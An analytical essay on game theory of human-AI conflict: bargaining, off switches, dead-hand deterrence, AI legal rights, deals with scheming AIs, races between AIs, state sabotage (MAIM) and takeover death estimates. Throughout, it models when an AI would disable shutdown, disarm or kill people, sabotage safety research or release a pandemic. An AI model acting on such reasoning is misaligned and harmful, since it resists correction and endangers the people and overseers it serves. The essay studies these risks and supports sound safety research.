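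If a conflict with AIs resembled a civil war, it might last for years. According to figures Powell cites, interstate wars between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, while 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually know how strong the other is, so disagreement about who is likely to win no longer explains why they keep fighting. Powell thinks commitment problems explain it better. Rebels who lay down their weapons have to trust a government that no longer needs to fear them, and AIs that surrendered their servers would be in a similar position.

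### Do rivals usually settle?

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a law professor, is more optimistic, because rivals in nature and in history usually reach arrangements that are not catastrophic. The bargaining model partly supports him, since it explains why most disputes end without a war. Slantchev adds that very few wars end with the loser's total destruction or disarmament. Anyone who assumes that conflicting goals must lead to a fight to the death has to explain why such fights are so rare.

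Whether this record applies to AI depends on why rivals settled. Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe in *An Economic Theory of War* that large and rapid economic shifts in power between states are exceedingly rare, so most of the peaceful cases come from conditions in which the theory predicts peace. They are much weaker evidence about a rival whose abilities could leap ahead within a few years. The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

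Taylor was describing only the cases in which war broke out, so his claim does not show that shifts in power usually lead to war. Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growth was enough to cause the First World War. He thinks this fear, combined with misjudgements about who would fight, made German leaders more willing to risk war. Brennan-Marquez could fairly say that even frightened rivals often find a way to coexist.

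The record from nature is weaker evidence, because a count of coexisting species leaves out those that their competitors eliminated. Animals also cannot redesign themselves during a contest, and few would gain from wiping out a rival everywhere on Earth.

A deal can also avoid war and still be very bad for the weaker side. When the AI is 99 percent likely to win, every division in the bargaining range leaves humans with about a hundredth of the resources. They might live well on that, but they could not hold the AI to the deal if it later grew stronger.

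## Does the power to hurt an AI protect humans or make them a target?

The power to hurt an AI can both protect humans and make them a target. If people can destroy much of what an AI values, it has a reason to offer them good terms, but it would also be safer without them. Which reason is stronger depends largely on whether people could still do the damage after the AI attacked. If they could, an attack would bring on the harm the AI is trying to avoid. If a surprise attack would disarm them, the AI has a reason to strike early.

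### Threats that survive an attack

Thomas Schelling and other nuclear-age strategists distinguished between weapons by whether they could survive a first strike. Bombers on an open airfield can devastate an enemy, but the enemy can destroy them on the ground by striking first, so in a crisis both sides have a reason to attack first. Submarines hidden at sea can survive an attack and retaliate, which strategists call a *second strike*, so the enemy gains little by going first.

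An off switch is like the bombers in that it endangers the AI every day until the AI disables it, and does nothing after that. With a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, the AI with modest aims values peace at 50.25 and a future free of threats at 100. If victory would end the danger, it attacks when its chance of winning is better than about even. But if humans could still do 50 worth of damage after being attacked, even certain victory would leave the AI with only 50, slightly less than the value of peace, so it would never attack.

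An unreliable deterrent gives partial protection. If the attack has an even chance of also destroying the means of retaliation, the AI's expected loss from retaliation is 25 and it attacks above 75 percent. If retaliation has only a one in ten chance of getting through, it attacks above 55 percent.

The table shows how much damage humans must be able to do after an attack in order to deter an AI that is certain to win. As in the earlier example, the ambitious AI receives the same as the modest AI in peace but could use ten times as much after a victory.

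| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of peace | Cost that deters the modest AI | Cost that deters the ambitious AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 91 | 991 |
| 1% | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 9 | 909 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 |

Humans are safest from the modest AI if they rarely threaten it in peacetime but can hurt it badly if it attacks. This is awkward for AI safety because people want an off switch so that they can use it in peacetime on an AI that turns out to be misaligned. The ambitious AI is hard to deter at any level of threat. A conflict loss of 50 raises the chance of winning it needs before attacking only from 5 to 10 percent.

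The AI must also believe that humans would retaliate. It might doubt this, because retaliation would not bring anyone back and survivors might prefer to surrender. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mentions a possible solution, a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AIs if the AIs took over. The idea is based on a Russian system that could launch nuclear weapons even after an attack had killed the country's leaders.

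Such a system doesn't depend on anybody's resolve, but it could go off by mistake. Suppose it has a 0.5 percent chance per period of destroying the modest AI by accident, on top of the 1 percent risk of shutdown. Peace is then worth only about 40 to the AI, and a retaliatory loss of 50 no longer deters it from attacking if its chance of winning is above 90 percent. A superintelligence might also be able to disable a dead hand before attacking, since the dead hand would be a computer system.

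Fear of retaliation can also make an attacker more thorough. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI that killed only the chief executive who wanted to shut it down would face reprisals from a much larger group of people. They therefore assume that any attack by either side would aim to disempower the other permanently. The ability to retaliate would make attacks on humans less likely, but it would give an AI that attacked anyway more reason to leave nobody able to respond.

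### Being needed and being feared

Humans have leverage over an AI if they can inflict losses on it or withhold something it needs. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni puts both into one model, in which humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive if humans cooperate, but keeps only a fraction θ of that productivity if they don't, so θ measures the AI's *independence*. If the two sides fail to agree, humans can also destroy a fraction γ of the AI's maximum output.

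Suppose the AI does not care about humans at all. If it gives them a share *x* and they cooperate, it produces 1 − *x*. If there is no agreement, it has all the resources to itself but produces only θ − γ. It will therefore agree only if *x* is below

1 − θ + γ

Humans also have a minimum share, *x*ₕ, which leaves them as well off as they were before AI. It can be much less than everything they used to have, because AI makes resources more productive for them. In the welfare function Mohseni uses in his calculations, if AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, they need only a tenth of the resources they had before. An AI that doesn't care about humans at all can leave them as well off as before only if *x*ₕ is below 1 − θ + γ.

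Suppose an AI would keep 95 percent of its productivity without people (θ = 0.95), and *x*ₕ is 0.10. If humans can destroy 3 percent of its output, the most it will concede is 0.08, and every agreement it would accept leaves people worse off than before AI. If they can destroy 6 percent, the limit rises to 0.11, and an agreement that leaves them better off becomes possible, assuming 0.11 is also enough to keep human workers and institutions functioning. Whether they get such an agreement depends on how well they bargain.

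Humans could reach the same limit of 0.11 without any threat if the AI depended on them a little more, with θ at 0.89 and γ at zero. Suppose they receive 0.105 in both cases, leaving the AI with 0.895. The more dependent AI would have had 0.89 without people, so it is slightly better off with them and has a reason to keep them alive. The threatened AI would have had 0.95, so it is worse off with them and would like to disarm them if it could do so with little loss to itself. For this reason, Mohseni does not count a relationship that rests only on threats as mutually beneficial.

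His model takes γ as given, so the AI cannot reduce it by striking first. In practice, γ should include only the damage humans could still do after an attack. If a surprise attack would destroy five-sixths of their means of retaliation, γ falls from 0.06 to 0.01, and the most the AI will concede falls from 0.11 to 0.06.

Growth has a similar effect, because the same damage becomes a smaller fraction of the AI's output. If the AI's output grows tenfold while the damage humans can do stays the same, γ falls from 0.06 to 0.006, and the limit falls to 0.056. Greater capability doesn't reduce the leverage humans have from being needed, as long as θ stays the same, because the AI's gains from cooperation grow in proportion to what it could produce alone. But Mohseni expects θ to rise too, as AIs learn to do all human work and robots take over the supply chain for computing.

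Growth could also help people by lowering *x*ₕ. If AI made resources twenty times as productive for humans instead of ten, humans would need only 0.05, and the limit of 0.056 would be enough. But *x*ₕ cannot keep falling indefinitely, because people will always need some land, food and energy, and the limit is zero once the AI is fully independent and humans can no longer hurt it.

### AIs that want little, or could go elsewhere

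This limit applies to an AI that has a use for every unit of resources. An AI with a satiable goal might need only 60 percent of them. Even if it were fully independent and had nothing to fear, it could leave the other 40 percent to humans without losing anything. That is four times what humans need in the example.

An AI with no use for people's resources could still attack humans for its own safety. Its only reason to do so might be the weapons people had built to protect themselves from an AI that did want their resources. Those weapons could deter this AI too if they would survive an attack, but otherwise building them would have made it an enemy.

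An AI with insatiable goals could also leave people well off if it cared enough about them. Mohseni calculates how much care this would take from an AI that no longer needs humans and holds all the bargaining power. In the example with *x*ₕ at 0.10, an AI that gets 10 units of output from all the resources would have to give human welfare about 73 percent of the weight in its decisions, and one that gets 1,000 units would have to give it 99.6 percent. These percentages depend on how one measures output and welfare, but the required weight approaches 100 percent if the AI's use for resources grows without limit compared with people's. It stays lower if the AI's goal is satiable, or if AI makes resources more valuable to humans as quickly as to itself.

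An independent AI might also leave people alone because it could get everything it wants elsewhere. But if it did want the land, energy and materials that people use, it could outbid them without a war. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks most people might still have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Smith makes an exception for the case where energy can be turned into computing power, because starving people to make more AI could then be profitable.

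### Giving AIs legal rights

If humans are safer when an AI benefits from having them around, they could try to increase that benefit. Salib and Goldstein propose using the law to do this. AIs are now property, so a company may delete or reprogram one whenever it likes, and it has good reason to do so if a replacement would share more of the company's goals. An AI that resists would face the police and perhaps the army. The company benefits from shutting the AI down, but much of the risk falls on everyone else the AI expects to side with the company.

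They represent the resulting conflict with these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Threatening the AI with further punishment would not help, since it already expects deletion.

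A right not to be deleted may not fully solve the problem. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it less harshly. The AI obeys because it gets 1,500 by obeying and would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans get 3,500. But if people became kinder and left the AI alone, it could gain 5,000 by attacking them.

The arrangement is also fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to share when the AI obeys. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so no division would satisfy both. In any case, the AI would have reason to doubt that humans would honor the right, because they would profit by taking it away.

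Salib and Goldstein prefer giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. Courts can enforce a sale like this, but contracts cannot secure peace directly, because no court would be left after a takeover to enforce a peace agreement. The right to sue for damages matters because people who could freely destroy an AI could also extort it. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy Jewish merchants to seize their money.

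In their model, each round of trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 rounds, both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have had by attacking. The game becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Mutual trade is now the best outcome for both sides, but mutual attack is still stable, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Peace requires less trust when the gains from trade are larger. If trade is worth a total of 6,000 to each side, each must think the other is more than 50 percent likely to keep the peace. If it is worth 10,000, about 17 percent is enough.

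The model also leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally only require more rounds of trade, but that is true only if both sides are extremely patient. With a discount factor β of 0.99, earning 3 per round forever is worth just 300, far less than 5,000. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, each round would have to be worth more than 50, or β would have to exceed 0.9994. Their numbers are only illustrative, and real trade with AIs could be enormously valuable, but the gains have to be large or come soon.

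They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims once traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade makes people less willing to fight, at least when neither side has become far stronger than the other.

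Barnett draws on the same proposal in his case for AI freedom. As long as people can modify or delete AIs at will, he expects each side to keep looking for better ways to outwit the other. He gives the example of an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it stole or used violence, people would probably deactivate it, and then it could make no paperclips. If it could own property, it would do better to earn money and buy them. Barnett would keep some controls on AIs alongside these rights. He thinks people would lose little by granting these rights if AIs turned out to share human goals, because the AIs could give their earnings to people.

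Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to Barnett, compares this to handing money to burglars so that they no longer need to pick locks. Whatever the law forbids, an AI that would gain by doing it has a reason to look for a way to do it unnoticed. He imagines an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of being caught. If being caught meant losing everything, the AI would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average, so a risk-neutral AI would release the pandemic.

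Barnett answers that people also have different goals and usually live together peacefully, because their institutions make cooperation worthwhile. Byrnes thinks this depends on a strong human desire to fit in, which powerful AIs may not share. Rights would give an AI a lawful way to get what it wants, which would remove one motive for violence. But they would not prevent crimes that benefit the AI more than lawful work, so society would still need to detect such crimes, which becomes harder as AIs grow more capable.

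### When the AI no longer needs to trade

Mohseni objects that trade stops protecting people as θ rises, because the gains from trading with them fall towards zero and breaking the agreement eventually becomes worth more to the AI than keeping it.

Suppose trade is worth 60 per round to the AI, β is 0.99, and a successful attack is worth 5,000 whenever it happens. If trade could continue forever, it would be worth 6,000, so the AI would keep the peace. If the AI expects to stop needing people after 100 rounds, its best option is to trade until then and attack afterwards, which is worth about 5,600, so trade only postpones the attack. Humans who foresaw this would have a reason to fight earlier, as in the preventive wars of the previous section. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no predetermined end.

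Like Goldstein's analysis of war, their argument leaves out the most powerful AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". But they expect AIs of moderate power to be the main concern in the short and medium term, and think the argument could apply even to a superintelligence because of *comparative advantage*. A lawyer may employ a secretary who types more slowly than she does, because typing would take time from her legal work. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still pay them to do some tasks so that it could concentrate on more valuable ones.

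People could add something to the AI's output through comparative advantage, but they also have to add enough to live on. If their work raises the AI's output by only 2 percent of its maximum, an AI that neither fears them nor cares about them will not give them the 10 percent of resources they need in the example. They get even the 2 percent only if the AI cannot get the same help for fewer resources elsewhere. In Mohseni's model, groups that could each supply what the AI needs undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A group has leverage if it controls a bottleneck, such as the supply of chips, and everyone else would have to rely on that group's goodwill.

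The economist Robin Hanson expects that people could retire on the income from their property, under laws that all parties accept. Somebody would have to enforce those laws after humans had lost their leverage. Mohseni argues that enforcement would come either from another AI, whose attitude to humans would then matter, or from a constraint built into the AI itself, which would be a form of alignment.

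### Paying misaligned AIs to cooperate

A more limited proposal is to make deals with misaligned AIs while they are still too weak to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* imagines an AI in March 2028 that secretly sabotages safety research but has no realistic chance of seizing power. Nine months later, its developers deploy a more capable successor, which eventually takes over. The first AI might have helped prevent the takeover if somebody had paid it.

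An AI that accepted such a deal could reveal its misalignment, stop the sabotage, report security flaws, or explain how copies of it secretly signal to one another. In return, developers would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The AI could have the money spent on a cause it cared about, on computing time to think about its own values, or on running copies of itself. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the deal. The delay would also give the AI a reason to want humans to stay in control, since otherwise it might never be paid.

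The AI accepts because its alternatives are poor. Redwood Research is considering AIs with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, directly or through a successor. The AI could help its successor take over and hope for a reward, but the successor may have different goals and, unlike humans, cannot make an offer now because it does not yet exist.

The less an AI trusts humans to keep a promise, the more they must offer it. Suppose an AI wants as many resources as possible and has a 1 percent chance of taking all of them. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that humans would keep their promise, they must offer it more than 4 percent of all resources. If its chance of taking over were 30 percent, even an offer of everything would not be enough at that level of trust. An AI with a satiable goal might accept a tiny share, as long as it thought humans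 were more likely to deliver it than a takeover was to succeed. Redwood Research also warns that an implausibly generous offer might make the AI more suspicious.

AIs have good reason to be suspicious of offers of payment. Developers routinely lie to them in tests, and an offer could be one more test. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research group Forethought, and Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* both attribute the difficulty of earning AIs' trust to developers' control over much of what AIs see and believe. Forethought wants companies to state publicly when they intend to be honest with AIs, early enough for the promise to appear in later models' training data. The Transformer magazine article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a version in which genuine offers would carry a credible "honest" tag and AIs would receive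 compensation when developers had deceived them for a safety test.

Simple deals are easier to believe. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, which do not depend on humans keeping long-term promises. *Risk-Averse AIs* makes a similar case for small payments. An AI would know that humans could easily afford them, and humans could build a record of paying. Small sums would also do little to help a misaligned AI take over.

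There is little evidence about whether payment works. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time and that the researchers donated the money. But offering money changed Claude's behaviour no more than offering a chance to take its objections directly to Fish. This may mean only that Claude cared more about being heard than about money.

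It is also unclear who a deal would bind, since an agreement with a model in one conversation may not affect what it does in another. Redwood Research's preferred solution is to train the model on documents that describe the deal. Payments might even encourage an AI to scheme so that it could sell the evidence. Peter Salib told Transformer that even a deal that went well could be bad for the AI, because its developers might respond to a confession by modifying it or refusing to deploy it.

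These deals would not restrain a superintelligence that was confident of winning, and Redwood Research does not claim that they would. But they might help people discover the danger before they build one. Humans' ability to shut down an early AI helps with this because it makes the AI's alternatives to a deal worse, but only if humans can also convince the AI that they won't shut it down if it cooperates.

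### A peace worse than the present

In Mohseni's model, an AI could also keep its agreements, never fight, and still leave people much worse off than they are now. Suppose that θ is still 0.95 and *x*ₕ is still 0.10, that humans cannot retaliate, and that they would lose half of their former welfare without an agreement. An AI with all the bargaining power would have to offer them only slightly more than they would have without an agreement, which is about 4 percent of resources under his welfare function. The AI could give up as much as 5 percent and still be better off than without humans, so both sides accept, and people are left with about half the welfare they had before AI.

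Byrnes describes a harsher version, in which an AI that could start a pandemic might demand money for not doing so. Paying would be better for both sides than the pandemic, so by Fearon's reasoning it counts as a successful bargain. But five minutes later, the same AI or another one could demand much more.

People could probably get better terms by negotiating early. Mohseni recommends binding AIs to future commitments while humans can still halt the development of more capable and independent systems, because any later agreement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. Enforcement would have to keep working against an AI that might by then be smart enough to evade it.

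## Would fighting among AIs endanger humans more than a war against them?

Fighting among AIs could be the greater danger, because an AI at war with an equal might lose if it made even the small sacrifices that would keep people alive. In his 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano called this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. When two AIs compete for resources, the one that develops a few days faster may end up with a much larger share, whereas a lone AI gains almost nothing from those days because the resources will still be there.

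### What a pause costs

Christiano expects that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. Suppose the delay is 30 days, and two AIs have equal industrial bases that double every 30 days. If one pauses to protect the habitat, the other doubles, and the paused AI's share of their combined industry falls from one half to one third. Both then grow at the same rate, so the AI that paused never catches up.

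| Length of the pause | Share of the AI that paused |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 49% |
| 1 week | 46% |
| 30 days | 33% |
| 90 days | 11% |

Greenblatt estimates that a lone AI would lose less than a billionth of its eventual resources by making the same 30-day pause. If the two rivals end up with resources in proportion to their industry, the one that pauses loses a third of what it would have had. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources to protect people would therefore do so if it were alone but let them die if it had an equal rival. The loss would be even larger if the AIs went to war and their chances of winning depended on the square of their industrial strength, because an AI with half its rival's industry would then win only 20 percent of the time.

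The AIs could avoid this loss by pausing together. The table shows each AI's share of the resources and what happens to the human habitat.

| | AI B pauses | AI B keeps building |
|---|---|---|
| AI A pauses | 1/2 each, habitat survives | A 1/3, B 2/3, habitat lost |
| AI A keeps building | A 2/3, B 1/3, habitat lost | 1/2 each, habitat lost |

This is a prisoner's dilemma unless the AIs care a great deal about people. An AI that values the habitat at less than a sixth of the total does better to keep building, whatever its rival does. Pausing alone would not save anyone, because the other AI would ruin the habitat anyway. Two AIs could therefore kill everyone even if both mildly preferred that people live. With more AIs, more of them must agree to a joint pause, and one that pauses alone falls further behind. If one of ten equal AIs paused alone, its share would drop from 10 percent to about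 5.

The example assumes that speed determines how the AIs divide resources. Speed would matter less if they had already agreed on a division under a treaty that both could enforce. Strong defences would help a slower AI keep what it already held, but not claim asteroids or planets that its rival reached first.

### How people would get hurt

An AI fighting an equal has a reason to seize power stations, chip factories and farmland that a lone AI could leave untouched, because its enemy may otherwise take them. It also has a reason to ignore the heat and waste from its own factories. Christiano thinks this kind of climate damage is a much more plausible danger to people than an AI blocking out the sun.

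An AI that attacked a rival's data centre in a city, or an electricity grid that also served hospitals, would kill people as a side effect. If the rival still relied on human workers, the attacker might also target them deliberately, for instance with a pathogen.

People could also become hostages. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AIs might threaten humans directly or threaten the AI systems that act for them. Threatening humans might work, but only against an AI that cares about them. A friendly AI among the combatants could therefore give the others a reason to endanger the people it was protecting.

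One proposed defence against such threats is a *surrogate goal*, which Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) describe in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* Developers would design an AI to react to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against what its overseers value. A blackmailer could then threaten to simulate clouds instead, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. But the blackmailer would have to believe that the harmless threat works just as well, and it might still prefer to threaten people if it had other reasons to hurt them.

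Surrender protects people less in a war among AIs than in a war between humans and an AI. An AI fighting humans no longer needs to attack them for its own safety once it has disarmed them. But when AIs fight each other, disarmed people can still be in danger because they live next to a target or use electricity that one side wants.

Rivalry among AIs could also help people. According to *the polarity problem draft*, an essay comparing a world with one dominant AI to a world with several, humanity might survive if enough of the AIs were aligned. Even if most were not, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do. But according to the essay, humanity could also become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs, and several AIs are safer than one only if lasting conflict is unlikely enough. The comparison with small states works best while humans still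 have something to offer an ally, such as factories or territory. An AI that could do without people would gain little from allying with them.

### Would the contest last?

Soares replied to Christiano that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected they disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage would make any conflict over resources short.

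How short a war among AIs would be depends on how fast they grow and how close together they start. If industry doubles every 30 days, an AI with a 30-day head start has twice as much as its rival, which may not be enough for a quick victory. If industry doubles every three days, the same head start gives it about a thousand times as much. Fast growth therefore supports Soares's view. Slow growth makes a decisive lead less likely, but it also means an AI loses less by being cautious. If industry doubled once a year, an AI that paused for 30 days while an equal rival kept growing would still have almost 49 percent of their combined industry. Christiano's scenario is most dangerous between these extremes, when a month's lead would matter a great deal but no AI has one yet.

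A leading AI might also rush before any rival caught up. A 30-day pause would erase a 30-day lead, and the AI might not know how close its hidden competitors were. An early victory would at least remove the need to hurry, so the winner could slow down and preserve the habitat, provided that people had survived until then.

Humans would probably have little chance to mediate a fight among AIs. Hammond and colleagues describe the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash, although later studies concluded that they did not cause it. Authorities could halt trading because they controlled the exchange. Perhaps nobody would have that kind of control over a war between AIs on separate networks.

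### Would more capable AIs avoid the waste?

Two AIs that understood all this would want to agree on a joint pause, and they might have better tools for it than governments have. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AIs could let each other inspect copies of themselves. The AIs could also build a new AI whose goal is to carry out a treaty, and hand control to it.

These tools matter because if one AI simply promises to pause no matter what, its rival does better to keep building. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes conditional commitments, where each agent's promise depends on what the others have promised. Two AIs could escape the prisoner's dilemma by each credibly committing to pause only if the other does. But these commitments may require the agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, according to the paper. An AI preparing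 for war would be especially reluctant to reveal its code.

Secrets can lead to war even when both sides reason well. Suppose AI A offers AI B a share of some resources, and a war would destroy a fifth of them. A knows B has an 80 percent chance of being weak, in which case it would accept slightly more than 20 percent of the resources, and a 20 percent chance of being strong, in which case it would fight if offered less than 50 percent. Offering 50 percent would guarantee peace and leave A with half. Offering just above 20 percent would leave A with almost 80 percent if B is weak, but would start a war that leaves A with 30 percent if B is strong. The low offer gets A about 70 percent on average, so A accepts a one in five chance of war even though it has estimated every probability correctly.

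A more intelligent A would make the same offer, and B might still have good reason to hide its strength. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general progress in AI may not remove such failures, because they come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability.

Clifton and colleagues discuss two ways AIs might learn the truth about each other. If AIs can prove how strong they are without revealing anything dangerous, the strongest will do so. Any AI that stays silent then looks weaker than it may be, so the next strongest has a reason to do the same, and so on. If the proof is sensitive, copies of the two AIs could meet in isolation, inspect each other and report back only what the AIs need for a bargain. An AI could also disclose a secret on condition that the other had already committed not to exploit it. In theory, two AIs that can make such conditional disclosures and commitments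 always have a peaceful agreement available.

Clifton and colleagues give several reasons why AIs might fail to reach an agreement. Early AIs might be able to start a destructive war before they could build a trustworthy successor or examine an opponent's workings. Even AIs that could do these things might not have time. In the example, an AI that spent 30 days making itself transparent while its rival kept building would fall to a third of the total, just as if it had paused to protect people. Very complex AIs might also be unable to prove how willing they were to fight, because the only way to find out could be to simulate what they would do in many situations, which could take a great deal of computation.

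The ability to make binding commitments can cause a war. Suppose two equal AIs could split everything evenly, but each can first bind itself to demand 70 percent and to fight if the other refuses. If only one does so, the other does better to accept 30 percent than to fight. If both do, they fight a war that destroys four-fifths of the resources, and each can expect only 10 percent. An AI does better by binding itself if it thinks its rival is less than 50 percent likely to do the same. If each puts that chance at 40 percent, both bind themselves and go to war. This happens even though they know each other's strength and keep their commitments, because each had to choose before it knew what the other had chosen.

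Clifton and colleagues suggest that AIs could reduce this risk by committing in advance to switch to a different bargaining procedure if their demands clash. The AIs would still need to choose compatible procedures, but agreeing on these may be easier than agreeing on the demands themselves. They also warn that making commitments somewhat more credible could worsen conflict by encouraging AIs to make more threats. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which becomes more profitable if victims can be sure that paying will restore their data.

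Some AIs might value their rivals' losses. If developers train AIs by selecting the ones that do best relative to their opponents, an AI can succeed by sacrificing some of its own score to lower an opponent's. Clifton and colleagues argue that this could produce spite, and a spiteful AI has less reason to avoid a war that hurts both sides. They think an AI would probably still see some downside to war, but even mild spite leaves fewer bargains that both sides would accept.

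Hammond and colleagues report some evidence of failures in language models, though the models tested are now old. In a 2024 test of how 15 models managed shared resources, including a fishing lake and a pasture, even the most advanced models avoided collapse only 54 percent of the time. This resembles the joint pause, since every participant gains by taking more while the others hold back. Hammond and colleagues also trained one model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones. Together, the two failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers had built the conflict into the training, so this result only illustrates how systems that work well alone can fail together. Superintelligent AIs should handle both tasks easily, but it is harder to know whether they would cooperate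 when the stakes were high and one side could gain permanently by cheating.

AIs might find it easier to cooperate with close copies of themselves. An AI facing a near-copy could reason that its opponent will probably make the same choice, so it can expect both to pause if it pauses and both to race if it races. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists endorse this reasoning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together readily. This makes a war between copies of one company's model less likely than a war between AIs from rival developers.

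### War between states over superintelligence

AIs that are each aligned with their own operators could also fight if the operators' interests diverge, as Hammond and colleagues point out. States might even go to war before anyone had built a superintelligence, to stop a rival from getting one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using this fear to keep the peace. A state that built a superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it didn't. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project either way, and the threat of sabotage might deter the state from starting it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. To keep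 the deterrence stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities.

The comparison with nuclear weapons no longer holds once a superintelligence exists. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the two cases in a formal model. Ignoring the fixed cost of the strike, a nuclear first strike with a 10 percent chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal is justified only if victory is worth more than nine times the damage from retaliation. With a 90 percent chance, victory has to be worth only more than a ninth of that damage. In the paper's AI race, the loser cannot retaliate, because a state that controls the new AI dominates its rival completely. Sabotage therefore has to work before the AI is finished, which gives a nervous government a reason to act early.

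According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cyberattacks would probably not be enough to eliminate a rival's AI programme. China and the United States, which lead AI development, both have nuclear weapons, and the paper argues that either is unlikely to attack the other over seemingly harmless research. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. But they might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the two powers.

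*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence and argues that it could slow both sides down instead of speeding them up. But the paper warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible, which would leave missile strikes as the only credible threat and make the situation dangerously unstable. Measures that protect an AI project from thieves and terrorists could therefore make war between states more likely.

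Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If so, rejecting MAIM as a policy would not remove the danger of sabotage, and governments could only try to make sabotage more predictable. That is a good argument for open data centres and clear warnings, but it doesn't show that the result would be stable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that states cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and that a state could enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

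Sabotage between states would also give a misaligned AI more reason to escape or disarm foreign governments. If they might destroy it at any time, its chance of shutdown, *h*, is higher. Sabotage reduces the danger overall only if it stops the AI before the AI can act on that motive.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could make preventive war less likely by convincing its adversaries that it would not trample them even if AI gave it the power to do so. A modest increase in their confidence might be enough to keep them from attacking. This promise, like a rising AI's promises, is hard to make credible. It also covers only an AI that the United States controls, so a rival that expected the Americans to lose control would still have a reason to attack, even if it trusted their intentions.

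## How many people would die, and does catastrophe require a war?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now alive would die, on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent. Catastrophe doesn't require a war, because people could permanently lose control of their future by surrendering, accepting a bad bargain, or gradually handing their work and decisions to machines.

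### One researcher's estimates

Greenblatt describes his figures as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and he did not derive them from a formal model or a survey. They are conditional on a takeover having happened, so they don't include the chance of one. He also counts people as dead if they are changed without their consent so drastically that they would consider it as bad as dying, such as by having their brains rewired to approve of the AI. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to die, in this broad sense, within 300 years.

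He estimates the deaths from three causes separately:

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% | no figure |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | no figure | 5% | 25% |

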